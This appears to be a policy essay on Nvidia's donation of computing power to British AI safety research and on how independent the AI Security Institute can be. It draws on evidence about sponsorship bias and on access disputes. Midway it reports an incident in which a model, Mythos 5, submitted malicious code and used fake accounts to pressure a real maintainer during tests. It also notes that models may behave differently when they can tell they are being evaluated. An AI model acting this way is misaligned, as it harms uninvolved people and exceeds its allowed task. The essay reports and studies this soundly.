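A donor influences which topics get studied whenever it funds some subjects and not others. Nvidia's gift is for work on agents and open models, so a team that wants to study how chatbots affect lonely teenagers will probably have to find computing power elsewhere. A donor's interests can also affect how a study is designed, for instance if researchers compare its product with a badly configured rival. Results the donor would not welcome may go unpublished, or be published with a more positive conclusion than the data justify. Researchers who hope for renewed support may also censor themselves by dropping projects they think the donor would dislike.

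Nvidia has already openly influenced the choice of topic by announcing what the gift is for, as public funders also do. Biased designs, hidden results and self-censorship are more serious because readers of the finished research can't easily see them.

### Drug trials

The evidence is strongest in medicine. Published trials usually declare who paid for them, and trials of similar drugs are often alike enough to compare, as *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined 75 papers covering more than 8,000 trials to compare industry-sponsored drug and device studies with those that had other sponsors.

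| Outcome | Risk ratio, industry compared with others | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from poor blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

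A risk ratio of 1.27 means that favourable results were 27% more common in the industry-sponsored studies. If 50 out of 100 other studies favoured a product, about 64 out of 100 industry-sponsored ones would. The interval for harms includes 1, so those four papers don't show a difference. Cochrane rated the evidence on effectiveness as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

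Weaker methods don't explain the gap. Cochrane found no difference between industry-sponsored studies and others in how they assigned patients to groups or followed them up, and the industry-sponsored studies were better at keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. The reviewers concluded that sponsorship causes a bias that the standard checks miss.

Companies may pay for large trials mainly when a drug already looks promising, which would partly explain the more favourable results without anyone having distorted the research. Nobody assigns sponsors to trials at random, so the comparison can't rule this out. But it would not explain why conclusions matched results less often in the industry-sponsored studies, because a promising drug should produce good results that nobody needs to exaggerate.

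According to TranspariMED (2017), which campaigns for openness in medical research, the reviewers found that sponsors can influence a study through how questions are framed and through selective reporting, among other ways. To illustrate selective reporting, suppose researchers run ten comparisons between two equally good sandboxes, and each wins five. If the researchers don't publish three of the first sandbox's losses, readers will see it win five times out of seven.

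Drug companies have sometimes suppressed data deliberately. GlaxoSmithKline failed to report safety data on its diabetes drug Avandia, and in 2012 it agreed to pay $3 billion to settle this and other charges, including illegal marketing. The Conversation's *Remove industry bias from clinical trials before it’s too late* warned that a sponsor's influence persists once its trials enter systematic reviews and treatment guidelines, where the sponsorship may be harder to see. The funding behind a benchmark could be similarly hard to see, since a company that quotes its agent's score and the customer who hears it are both unlikely to look up who paid for the computers.

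Bias is also hard to detect in a field that one company dominates. *Negative pressure wound therapy* examined research on a treatment that uses suction to help wounds heal. One manufacturer had sponsored about two-thirds of the randomised trials. Researchers had linked industry sponsorship to unsuitable comparisons and limits on data sharing elsewhere in medicine, but there was too little evidence to tell whether it had affected research on this treatment. If most British research on agent safety came to rely on Nvidia, outsiders would also struggle to find independent studies to compare it with.

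Cochrane's searches ended in 2015, and the later journal version by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues used the same ones. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 newer trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 279 of the 303 trials funded only by industry (92%), and in 85 of the 106 that also had other funding (80%). The gap was similar between trials with and without an author from industry. The results favoured the sponsor in 90% of trials that made their full protocol available and 84% of those that did not, a difference that could easily be chance. These trials therefore offer little support for the idea that openness about methods is enough to prevent bias.

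The lower figure for mixed funding is mildly encouraging for BOLD and SOFAIR, which have public money as well as computing power from Nvidia. But all 409 trials are among the most cited, and striking successes attract citations, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary research.

### AI research

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. It identified funders from the papers' acknowledgements and counted Nvidia among the large technology companies. Industry funded about 10% of the papers published from 2018 to 2022, while public and non-profit bodies funded about half. The industry share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

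The industry-funded papers were cited more, with a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, against 4% and 2% for the other two groups, but this comparison is less reliable. The percentages match each group's h5-index (the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each) divided by its number of papers. The index usually grows more slowly than the number of papers, so this calculation favours the smallest group, the industry-funded papers.

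Funding type explains little of why some papers are cited more than others. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 and interpret it as 13.3% of the variance, but the share of variance is the square of the correlation, which is under 2%.

The study found only small differences in subject matter between industry-funded papers and others. In industry-funded papers, 77% of citations were to the ten most-cited fields, compared with 75% in papers with other funding and 72% in unfunded ones. Industry-funded papers also cited each other more than average, but this tendency was even stronger within each of the other two groups. These results are weak evidence that company money narrows research.

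These figures don't measure whether the findings favoured the sponsor, which Cochrane measured for drugs. The data also end in 2022, before most research on today's agents. Because acknowledgements are incomplete, the true share of industry support may be higher. Gnewuch and Ruas point out that support can include computing power, models or expertise as well as money.

Company ties may be more common in research on AI's social effects. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier study in which 59% of papers on ethical and societal questions in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. A tie could be anything from a current salary to an old grant, so the figure includes any paper with a potential conflict of interest, whether or not it affected the research.

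Self-censorship is especially hard to measure because a researcher who never proposes a study leaves no record of it. In a 2018 survey of academics who had led company-funded clinical trials, Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues found that most considered the collaboration beneficial, but some reported a loss of academic freedom. Such surveys miss anyone who has adapted to a sponsor without noticing.

AI researchers may also be thinking about their next job. Gnewuch and Ruas cite research in which a quarter of AI researchers at five top institutions moved to industry. A doctoral student at Oxford might therefore avoid criticizing Nvidia even without expecting more computing power from it. Researchers could look for self-censorship by comparing the projects that laboratories propose just before a donor decides on renewal with those they propose at other times.

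### What Nvidia could gain or lose

Nobody appears to have published evidence that Nvidia has influenced British safety research through this gift. Koopman reported a risk before any researcher had used the donated machines. The case for premise 7 therefore depends on how closely the gift resembles the sponsorship researchers have studied.

Nvidia's gift only partly resembles drug companies' funding of trials. A drug company usually pays for tests of its own product, and often designs the trial and analyses the data. Most of the agents that British researchers test will run on other companies' models, and the announced terms give Nvidia no role in designing the studies. But Nvidia has a financial interest in some of the model developers. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and many developers are its customers.

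The comparison with drug trials fits best when researchers test OpenShell and Sentry, Nvidia's agent safeguards. In *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*, Hong (2026) quotes Nvidia vice president Justin Boitano as saying that the new platform "could have stopped the breach" in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. The company also says that Sentry can quarantine an escaping agent in milliseconds. Independent researchers could test both claims by recreating the attack on a copy of the affected systems. If the agents still escaped, the researchers would have to publish a result that embarrassed the company that supplied their computers.

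Nvidia's interests in other research questions are more mixed:

| Question | A finding that could hurt Nvidia | A finding that could help it |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous are agents? | Governments should slow AI development | Companies should buy more safeguards |
| Can open models be safe? | Users can easily remove the protections | Outside scrutiny makes them safer |
| Would limits on computing power reduce the danger? | Yes, substantially | No, better safeguards would do more |
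| Can governments track advanced chips? | Yes, and they should make every buyer accept it | Yes, so they can safely allow more exports |

In September Huang told CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030, and he has said that governments should regulate actual harm instead of hypothetical harm. Hong observed that fast development helps Nvidia sell chips, but that more security against rogue agents would also raise demand for them. Nvidia could therefore profit from research that finds agents dangerous, if the proposed solution is more equipment.

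Huang also opposes a general AI slowdown. After the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a more measured pace, he said the US should move as fast as it can (Free Press Journal, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*). But he told CBS that speed must not compromise safety, and weeks earlier he had advised laboratories to pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). A finding that governments should cap the computing power used to train models would still threaten Nvidia's main source of income.

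Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models, which are also a research topic. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) announced that Nvidia would buy Hugging Face, a site with more than 3 million models. He promised that it would stay open to every model builder and that users would not need Nvidia's chips. If British researchers found that some kinds of open model were too dangerous to publish, they would be recommending limits on what Nvidia's new subsidiary could host.

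Chip tracking matters to AI safety because governments that agreed to limit dangerous training would need to know where the large concentrations of chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require companies to verify the location of advanced chips, mainly to stop smuggling to China. One method is to send a signal to a chip and time the reply. Since nothing travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than about 1,500 kilometres away.

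The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. The question was still politically important in November, when The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026) reported that three chip measures might go into the annual defence bill.

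Huang softened his company's position on 3 December. In written evidence to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, he described Fleet Intelligence, a new Nvidia technology that helps to detect smuggling, and said that no company could stop smuggling alone. He gave his position as chief executive, which conflicts with the November account of his resignation. He also told the senators that America benefits when "the world’s AI infrastructure is built on American technology". He was openly stating Nvidia's interest in the outcome that worries critics of the British gift, but this doesn't show that Nvidia made the gift to bring it about.

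Nvidia has offered to help SOFAIR, one of the named recipients, even though SOFAIR's lighter designs could lead some customers to buy fewer data-centre chips if they succeed. This doesn't fit easily with the idea that Nvidia supports only convenient research. However, cheaper AI could also attract enough new users to raise total demand, so Nvidia may not see much of a threat.

### Research that might not happen otherwise

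Supporters of the gift can answer that without donated computing, some safety research will not happen, leaving AI developers to study themselves. Developers are more like drug companies than Nvidia is, because they test their own products, employ the researchers and decide what to publish. A British team using donated computing would also have a conflict of interest, but usually a less direct one.

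For years, university researchers have had far less computing power than companies. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that the average industry model in 2021 was 29 times the size of the average academic one. In 2024 Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about three times the number of GPUs in Isambard-AI. By 2025 the American developer xAI had about 200,000 GPUs at its Memphis site. Nvidia's gift, by the earlier estimate of about 1,900 GPUs, would equal about 1% of that number.

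Testing a finished model takes much less computing than training one, so the gap matters less for some safety research than these figures suggest. The government's allowance for trying out a public machine would cover three runs of the 3,200-hour benchmark described earlier. The gift would be more valuable to researchers who want to retrain open models, test hundreds of possible defences or use other models to attack an agent continuously for weeks.

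Even with more computing power, outside safety researchers would need a company's permission to look inside its closed models, and they might not learn about failures the company keeps private.

The gain also depends on what the researchers would have done instead. If a team uses the machines to check a safety claim that only the developer had tested, the public gets a second assessment from people with less at stake. But if the team abandons a publicly funded study of chip tracking because free computing is available for work on sandboxes, the gift has changed what the team studies. Readers who found no bias in any of its published sandbox results might still not know about the study it gave up.

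## How independent the AI Security Institute can be

A testing body is independent if it can choose its questions and methods, and decide what to publish, without the consent of anyone with a stake in the results. Four groups have a stake in AISI's results: donors, the companies whose models it tests, British ministers and foreign governments. AISI can be free of one group and still depend on another. For example, public funding protects it from donors but lets ministers cut its budget.

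AISI's independence matters to the debate over Nvidia's gift because a biased benchmark does little damage unless someone influential adopts it uncorrected. AISI is the British body best equipped to notice the bias, but it also has to be free to point it out.

### Money, machines and staff

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has little need for donors. It describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so taxpayers fund it and civil servants run it. The government gave its predecessor £100 million in 2023. AISI also gets part of the new money for security in October's Budget and part of £200 million from the last Spending Review, but the Prime Minister's Office did not give AISI's share in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

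When the government launched AISI in 2023, it also promised the institute priority access to public supercomputers. AISI can therefore manage without donated GPU-hours, although the largest of those supercomputers, Isambard-AI, runs on Nvidia chips.

AISI works with corporate donors on the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 to give grants to outside researchers. Anthropic was among the backers, Amazon's cloud division offered computing credits, and OpenAI joined in early 2026. Anyone who objects to Nvidia's gift because of the donor's interests should object at least as strongly to this programme, since AISI tests Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

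AISI's staff also link it to the companies. It had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Experience like his is hard to find outside such companies. But AISI pays less than the private sector (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*), so its staff may expect to earn more later at a company they now test.

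Such ties have also raised concerns about another public body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research. Its chair, Matt Clifford, who used to advise the prime minister on AI, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 and intended to stay on as chair. In her House of Commons letter of 4 September, Chi Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between the two organisations.

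### How AISI gets the models

AISI's primary role is to test new models before and after release, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026). It needs the developer's consent to test a model before release. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that it will see new models or hear about incidents, or that a company will act if AISI thinks a model is less safe than the company does.

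Developers also decide how much access testers get. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends standard names for three levels of access. Black-box access lets testers send the model prompts and read its answers. White-box access lets them examine its parameters. Grey-box access is between the two. For example, the developer might turn off some safeguards so that testers can see what the model would do without them. A company that disliked AISI's last report could offer less access or less time without refusing outright, and outsiders might never find out.

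Once a model is released, AISI can usually pay to use it like any other customer, without needing a favour from the developer. But by then the public already has the model, and AISI may get only black-box access.

AISI can test open models without the developers' permission. It ran cyber security tests on two Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI can therefore learn a good deal from open models about what advanced models can do, as long as it can wait a few months. It can't learn from them whether a particular closed model has good safeguards.

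The AI Security Institute cannot get access to a closed model by paying for it or downloading it if the developer gives it only to chosen users, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 in September 2026.

### When Washington asked developers to wait

Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. Kelly (2026) reported on 9 September, in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, that AISI had never before missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. By 25 September, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) described a second such case within a month.

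The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the story originated with Politico, which named the Office of the National Cyber Director as the source of the request. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. An American official said the policy aimed to secure US systems first and applied "because they're American companies".

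On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. It lasted longer for Anthropic, since Kelly's first article appeared 32 days before the reversal.

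The US government had been taking more control of access to AI models for months. CNBC reported in July, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration had begun to decide which organisations could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, described this as a shift of power away from the technology companies. A White House official denied to CNBC that the White House approves private companies' releases.

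Nobody has shown that Washington was punishing AISI for a critical report, and the official's explanation had nothing to do with AISI's findings. In one way this is more worrying, because AISI could have lost access even if it had praised every American model it tested. Anthropic appears to have complied with a request, without a law or formal order requiring it to.

### Ministers and their advisers

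AISI has no statute of its own, so ministers can rename it, move it to another department or close it without new legislation. Kyle (2025), then science secretary, wrote to Onwurah that he had announced at a conference in Munich that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He said the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as weapons, cyber attacks and crime. On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore uses of its models in public services. The department running AISI was therefore also seeking help from a company whose products AISI tested.

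Burnham abolished DSIT in July 2026, which showed how little legal protection AISI has. On 30 November AISI's website still described the institute as part of DSIT.

Its senior staff have also been close to prime ministers. Henry de Zoete, one of its two directors, advised Rishi Sunak on AI, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, became Keir Starmer's AI adviser in 2025. These ties help AISI get its warnings heard but could make it reluctant to contradict the government in public.

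In late November de Zoete and his fellow director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about the growing risks. Burnham asked them to publish the letter, which AISI posted as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The directors warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

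That is a blunt assessment, but it helped Burnham, who was calling for international action the same day. A better test of AISI's independence would be a letter that the prime minister did not want to publish, such as one criticising the government's own use of AI.

The government can fund a body without giving ministers this much control over it. The Treasury pays for the Office for Budget Responsibility, which publishes forecasts that often embarrass chancellors. A 2011 Act gives that office complete discretion over how it does its job and a right to the government information it needs, but AISI has no comparable protection.

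### Does having few domestic developers weaken AISI?

The News International's observation that Britain has no major AI developer suggests another way in which AISI could lose its independence:

1. Companies that answer to another state build most of the models that AISI needs to test.
2. AISI needs their permission to test closed models before release.
3. No British law compels them to give it.
4. The companies, or the state they answer to, can therefore withdraw access.
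5. AISI knows this, so it may soften or drop a critical report.

Conclusion: having few domestic developers makes AISI less independent.

The first four steps are well supported. The Commons business committee found that firms headquartered in the US and China develop most of the leading models, and listed the lack of statutory access powers among ten gaps in Britain's framework. The events of September showed that access can stop. It was also never easy to get. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had still not given AISI access to their models before release, months after companies had agreed at a British summit to let governments test them.

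Step 5 is much less certain, because AISI has published results that companies would not have welcomed. Computer Weekly reported on an AISI study that found ways around the safeguards of every system tested. AISI also credited the companies with progress, because its testers needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak (a method that defeats a model's safety rules across many kinds of request), up from minutes several generations of models earlier. Since every system had failed, the finding did not hurt one company much more than the others.

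AISI singled out a company in its work on Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. In July 2026, during AISI's cyber security tests, several models took action against real people who had nothing to do with the tests. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and set up fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm. It published an incident report even though its own test environment had failed to contain the models.

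Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated too. It frequently attacked even in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, but the problems were especially prominent in Mythos 5.

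AISI published this work on 23 October, only 12 days after the report that it could again receive American models early. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI also disagreed publicly with Anthropic about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training, which would reflect much better on the developer, or because they could tell they were being evaluated.

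This is good evidence against step 5, but it is only one case, and AISI could hardly have stayed silent about an attack on outsiders. Anthropic had also investigated the incident, so AISI wasn't revealing a secret. If AISI had toned down a report before publication, nobody outside would know. Comparing its private drafts with the published versions would be the best way to find out, and a parliamentary committee could ask to see some of the drafts.

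### What makes a developer domestic

Whether Britain has few domestic AI developers depends on what counts as "domestic". Google DeepMind is the hardest to classify because its founders started it in London in 2010 but sold it to Google in 2014.

| What is in Britain | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | What Britain could do with it, given the right law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Yes | No | Question executives and demand documents |
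| Controlling owners | No | No | Reduce a foreign parent's say over access |
| The trained model | Probably not | Probably not | Secure a copy that no foreign order could withdraw |
| Customers | Yes | Yes | Make testing a condition of sale |

Google DeepMind's London headquarters seems to help AISI in informal ways. Politico reported in 2024 that DeepMind was the only company to have allowed anything close to testing before release, and AISI has since signed a research agreement with it. People who work in the same city find it easier to build trust and share methods.

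But hosting a company's headquarters gives Britain little power over it without a law to enforce. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians wrote an open letter, which Google could have ignored, accusing the company of breaking a safety promise made at a summit that Britain had co-hosted. They said Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a full account of its safety tests.

Ownership matters more if Washington objects to AISI getting a model. The White House's request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, but the official's reason, that they are American companies, also applies to Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. If Washington told Alphabet to withhold a model from AISI, DeepMind's researchers in London would probably have to comply.

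Like Cosine, Wayve and Ineffable Intelligence are British-founded companies building large models. Wayve, in London, develops AI that drives cars. David Silver, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded Ineffable Intelligence, also in London, to build systems that learn mainly from their own experience. None of the three companies has released a general-purpose model that rivals those of Anthropic or OpenAI, so the premise is true of frontier developers, though it would be wrong about British AI as a whole.

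British customers may matter most for a legal power to test models, because a state can regulate what foreign companies sell on its territory. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, for example, Ofcom can already fine foreign websites that have British users. If leading AI developers want to sell in Britain, they are only partly outside its jurisdiction, although the business committee described them as outside it. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models on the EU market so it can evaluate them.

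A law based on sales in Britain would still not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering there. A company could also respond to such a law by launching its models later in Britain than elsewhere.

### Why an outsider may be freer to criticise

Britain has few AI developers of its own, which could also make AISI more independent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI can act as an "honest broker" on technical questions partly because neither AI superpower created it. AISI can find a serious fault in an American model without threatening a national champion, many British jobs or a company that ministers have promoted abroad.

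American testers face more pressure of this kind. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. When the Trump administration renamed the centre in June 2025, it also asked the centre to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. An evaluation that gave foreign governments a reason to restrict American models would conflict with that task.

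If Britain did gain a frontier developer of its own, AISI might find it harder to be independent. Through the Sovereign AI Fund, ministers could own part of the developer while also being in charge of AISI, which would test it. A damaging test result could reduce the value of the public's shares. Anyone who wants both a British frontier developer and an independent AISI should therefore want to separate AISI from ministers first.

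Britain still has interests to protect, because ministers want American companies to build data centres and are counting on credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for the new laboratory on biological threats. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that the government had focused on AI's benefits for growth, although it had taken important steps on national security. The same ministers could press the institute to avoid upsetting a foreign investor, though perhaps less strongly than they would to protect a national champion.

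AISI's expertise also gives companies a reason to cooperate. It has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and developers would rather AISI found a fault than a hacker did. Some tests also require very sensitive knowledge that companies lack, which is why the government argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that only governments can evaluate certain national security risks. A chemical weapons test, for instance, is more useful if the people marking the model's answers know which ones would work.

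How much leverage this gives AISI depends on the alternatives to it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that it faces growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits. The US government can supply its own secret knowledge, and American companies care more about its approval than about Britain's. AISI's expertise may have helped to restore access in October, but the White House did not publicly explain why it changed its mind.

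### Nvidia's ties to AISI and the companies it tests

The recipients Nvidia has named are universities, so the gift would reach AISI mainly through their research and students. AISI might adopt a benchmark that an Oxford team built on donated machines, or hire a doctoral student who learned to test agents with OpenShell. AISI already has Inspect, so it would not need to use Nvidia's tools in either case.

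Standards are a more important way the gift could affect AISI's independence. Burnham has said that AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Research on the donated machines is unlikely to have much effect by then, but AISI will probably revise the standards for years. If many of the tests available for those revisions come from Nvidia's programme, AISI may find it hard to avoid using them.

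Nvidia has several other connections to AISI's work. It supplies chips to most of the companies that AISI tests and for Isambard-AI. AISI can download and test Nvidia's Nemotron models without permission, and Nvidia may soon own Hugging Face, where AISI can download other companies' open models. None of this gives Nvidia a say in what AISI publishes. Nvidia could hinder AISI by delaying chips or support, but that would risk offending the government of a country where it hopes to see many data centres built.

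Nvidia has also invested in OpenAI and in xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, and has agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. A damning report from AISI could lower the value of those stakes. But $10 billion is only about 12 days' revenue for Nvidia's data-centre business, so the company has more to lose if safety findings reduce demand for chips than if they hurt any one developer.

In December Nvidia also agreed, along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, to set up an internal safety team and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. These deadlines implement voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September.

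Four of the six had faced questions in Parliament on 13 October about how they work with AISI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) lists representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind on one panel, after former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. Nvidia, which announced its gift the same day, was not on that panel.

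Under the White House arrangement, Nvidia is in a similar position to the companies AISI tests. Auditors need methods, and British university research on agents would be an obvious source. Nvidia could then be audited partly with tests that researchers had developed using computing power it donated. The companies also choose and pay their auditors, so AISI, despite its limits, would be more independent of the companies than the auditors are.

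### Proposals to give AISI legal powers

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and the government made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, from the Tony Blair Institute, described an AI bill that officials were drafting. More than two years after the manifesto, Rough found that the government had still not introduced a bill.

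Ministers have a new power, under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, to make regulations on AI safety. It mainly concerns harm from illegal AI-generated content, and they had not used it by mid-October. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reported that the government also planned to change legislation and introduce a new way of responding to AI incidents. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours, and would cover data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. The government's summary of the bill lists no power for AISI to demand a model.

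ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, proposed making AISI a regulator that could oversee frontier developers and enforce safety standards. It pointed out that the government had already promised to turn AISI into a statutory body. ControlAI called its proposed regulator independent but wanted it to sit under DSIT. The proposal would have given AISI much more power over companies, but would not necessarily have made it independent of ministers.

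Regulatory powers could also make developers less open with AISI. Companies now share information with AISI partly because it can't punish them. If it could fine them or stop a release, their lawyers might tell engineers to hand over only what the law required. One solution would be to give enforcement to another body, such as Ofcom, and leave testing to AISI.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri would make AISI less reliant on early access. They want it to help British testing firms grow, turn Inspect into an industry standard, and set requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure. The national accreditation service could then certify those firms. Their plan would need a political decision to widen AISI's remit, and they warn against spreading its technical staff across too much work or making it a funder of research. Britain would also know less about the most dangerous models before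 their release, and gaining that knowledge was the main reason for creating AISI.

The business committee has made the most detailed recent proposals. The gaps it identified include powers of access, independent checks of companies' safety claims, compulsory incident reporting and a power to halt a model's deployment. The committee wants the government to explain how existing and new laws would work together, and is separately collecting evidence on a global safety convention.

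For now, Burnham is relying on companies to cooperate. He has asked them to be open about the risks and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and wants it to let independent experts check how developers manage risk.

A law on access would work best against a reluctant company, and less well against an interruption like the one in September. If British law required Anthropic to hand over a model and the US government forbade it, Anthropic would almost certainly obey Washington and, if necessary, keep the model out of Britain. Only an agreement with the United States could prevent that, and the current US administration changed its policy twice in 2026. The British government normally has two months to answer a select committee, so it has until 18 January 2027 to say whether it will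 legislate.

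## Terms that would answer the criticism

Nobody had signed a contract when Nvidia announced its gift, so the company, its cloud partners and the universities could still agree terms that answer the criticism. Bandyopadhyay proposed open publication and a link to the national evaluation agenda. These terms address the claim about standards, but they would not make Britain less reliant on American chips.

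### Open publication

Publishing the work mainly weakens premise 8, that people will adopt slanted benchmarks without correcting them, because people can't correct a slant they can't see. In the invented example of agents A and B, the published scores alone would have misled everyone. With the sandbox policy, readers could have noticed that agents were allowed to email confidential files to anybody, and with the full records they could have counted the harm. A contract should therefore list what researchers must publish, including the policy, the scoring rule, the software versions and the records of failed runs.

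Researchers should also publish their plans before they start, so that outsiders can ask about any results left unpublished. Experience in medicine suggests this won't be enough, since highly cited trials with public protocols favoured their sponsors about as often as those without.

Safety tests are also harder to publish in full than most research. If developers train their models on published tasks, a high score may show only that a model has seen the questions before. The team could publish 80 of its 100 tasks and give the other 20 to AISI. A complete record of a successful attack can be used to repeat it, so researchers will sometimes have to withhold material that outsiders need, and someone other than Nvidia should decide when they do.

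### A link to the national evaluation agenda

Koopman's article does not identify a document that Bandyopadhyay had in mind, and several could qualify. AISI published its approach to evaluations in February 2024 and a broader research agenda in May 2025. *Our priority research areas*, written for applicants to AISI's Alignment Project, covers how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. None of these documents binds a university that accepts computing power from Nvidia. A contract that merely mentioned "the national evaluation agenda" would leave both sides free to decide later what the phrase meant.

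AISI's two questions would make a good basis for the link. Sandboxes such as OpenShell help with the first, stopping an agent that misbehaves, but much less with the second. If the contract required work on both, researchers would find it harder to produce only benchmarks that reward containment.

The link could also do harm. If the government designs the programme to supply national standards, a slanted benchmark will reach the people who approve agents sooner than one from an ordinary university project would, so AISI would need enough staff to check each benchmark before adopting it.

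Public funders have blind spots too. AISI acknowledged that its list of research problems was more detailed in areas where its teams or collaborators had already worked, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge them. It also invited proposals on problems outside the list. The contract could likewise reserve, say, a fifth of the computing time for problems AISI has not listed.

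### Who chooses the projects

Most of the gift is for the wider research community, so someone has to choose between applicants. If Nvidia helps choose, researchers will have a reason to propose work it would like, which is one way a company's support could sway them (premise 7).

Nvidia is a partner in Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR), but the rules in UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* already give suppliers no role in choosing projects. Each applicant reviews up to five proposals from a pool other than their own, so they can't improve their chances by marking down a rival. UKRI then sorts the proposals into three tiers. The top tier has priority and the middle tier may get what is left, with some random selection among strong proposals. A team from UKRI and DSIT makes the final decision.

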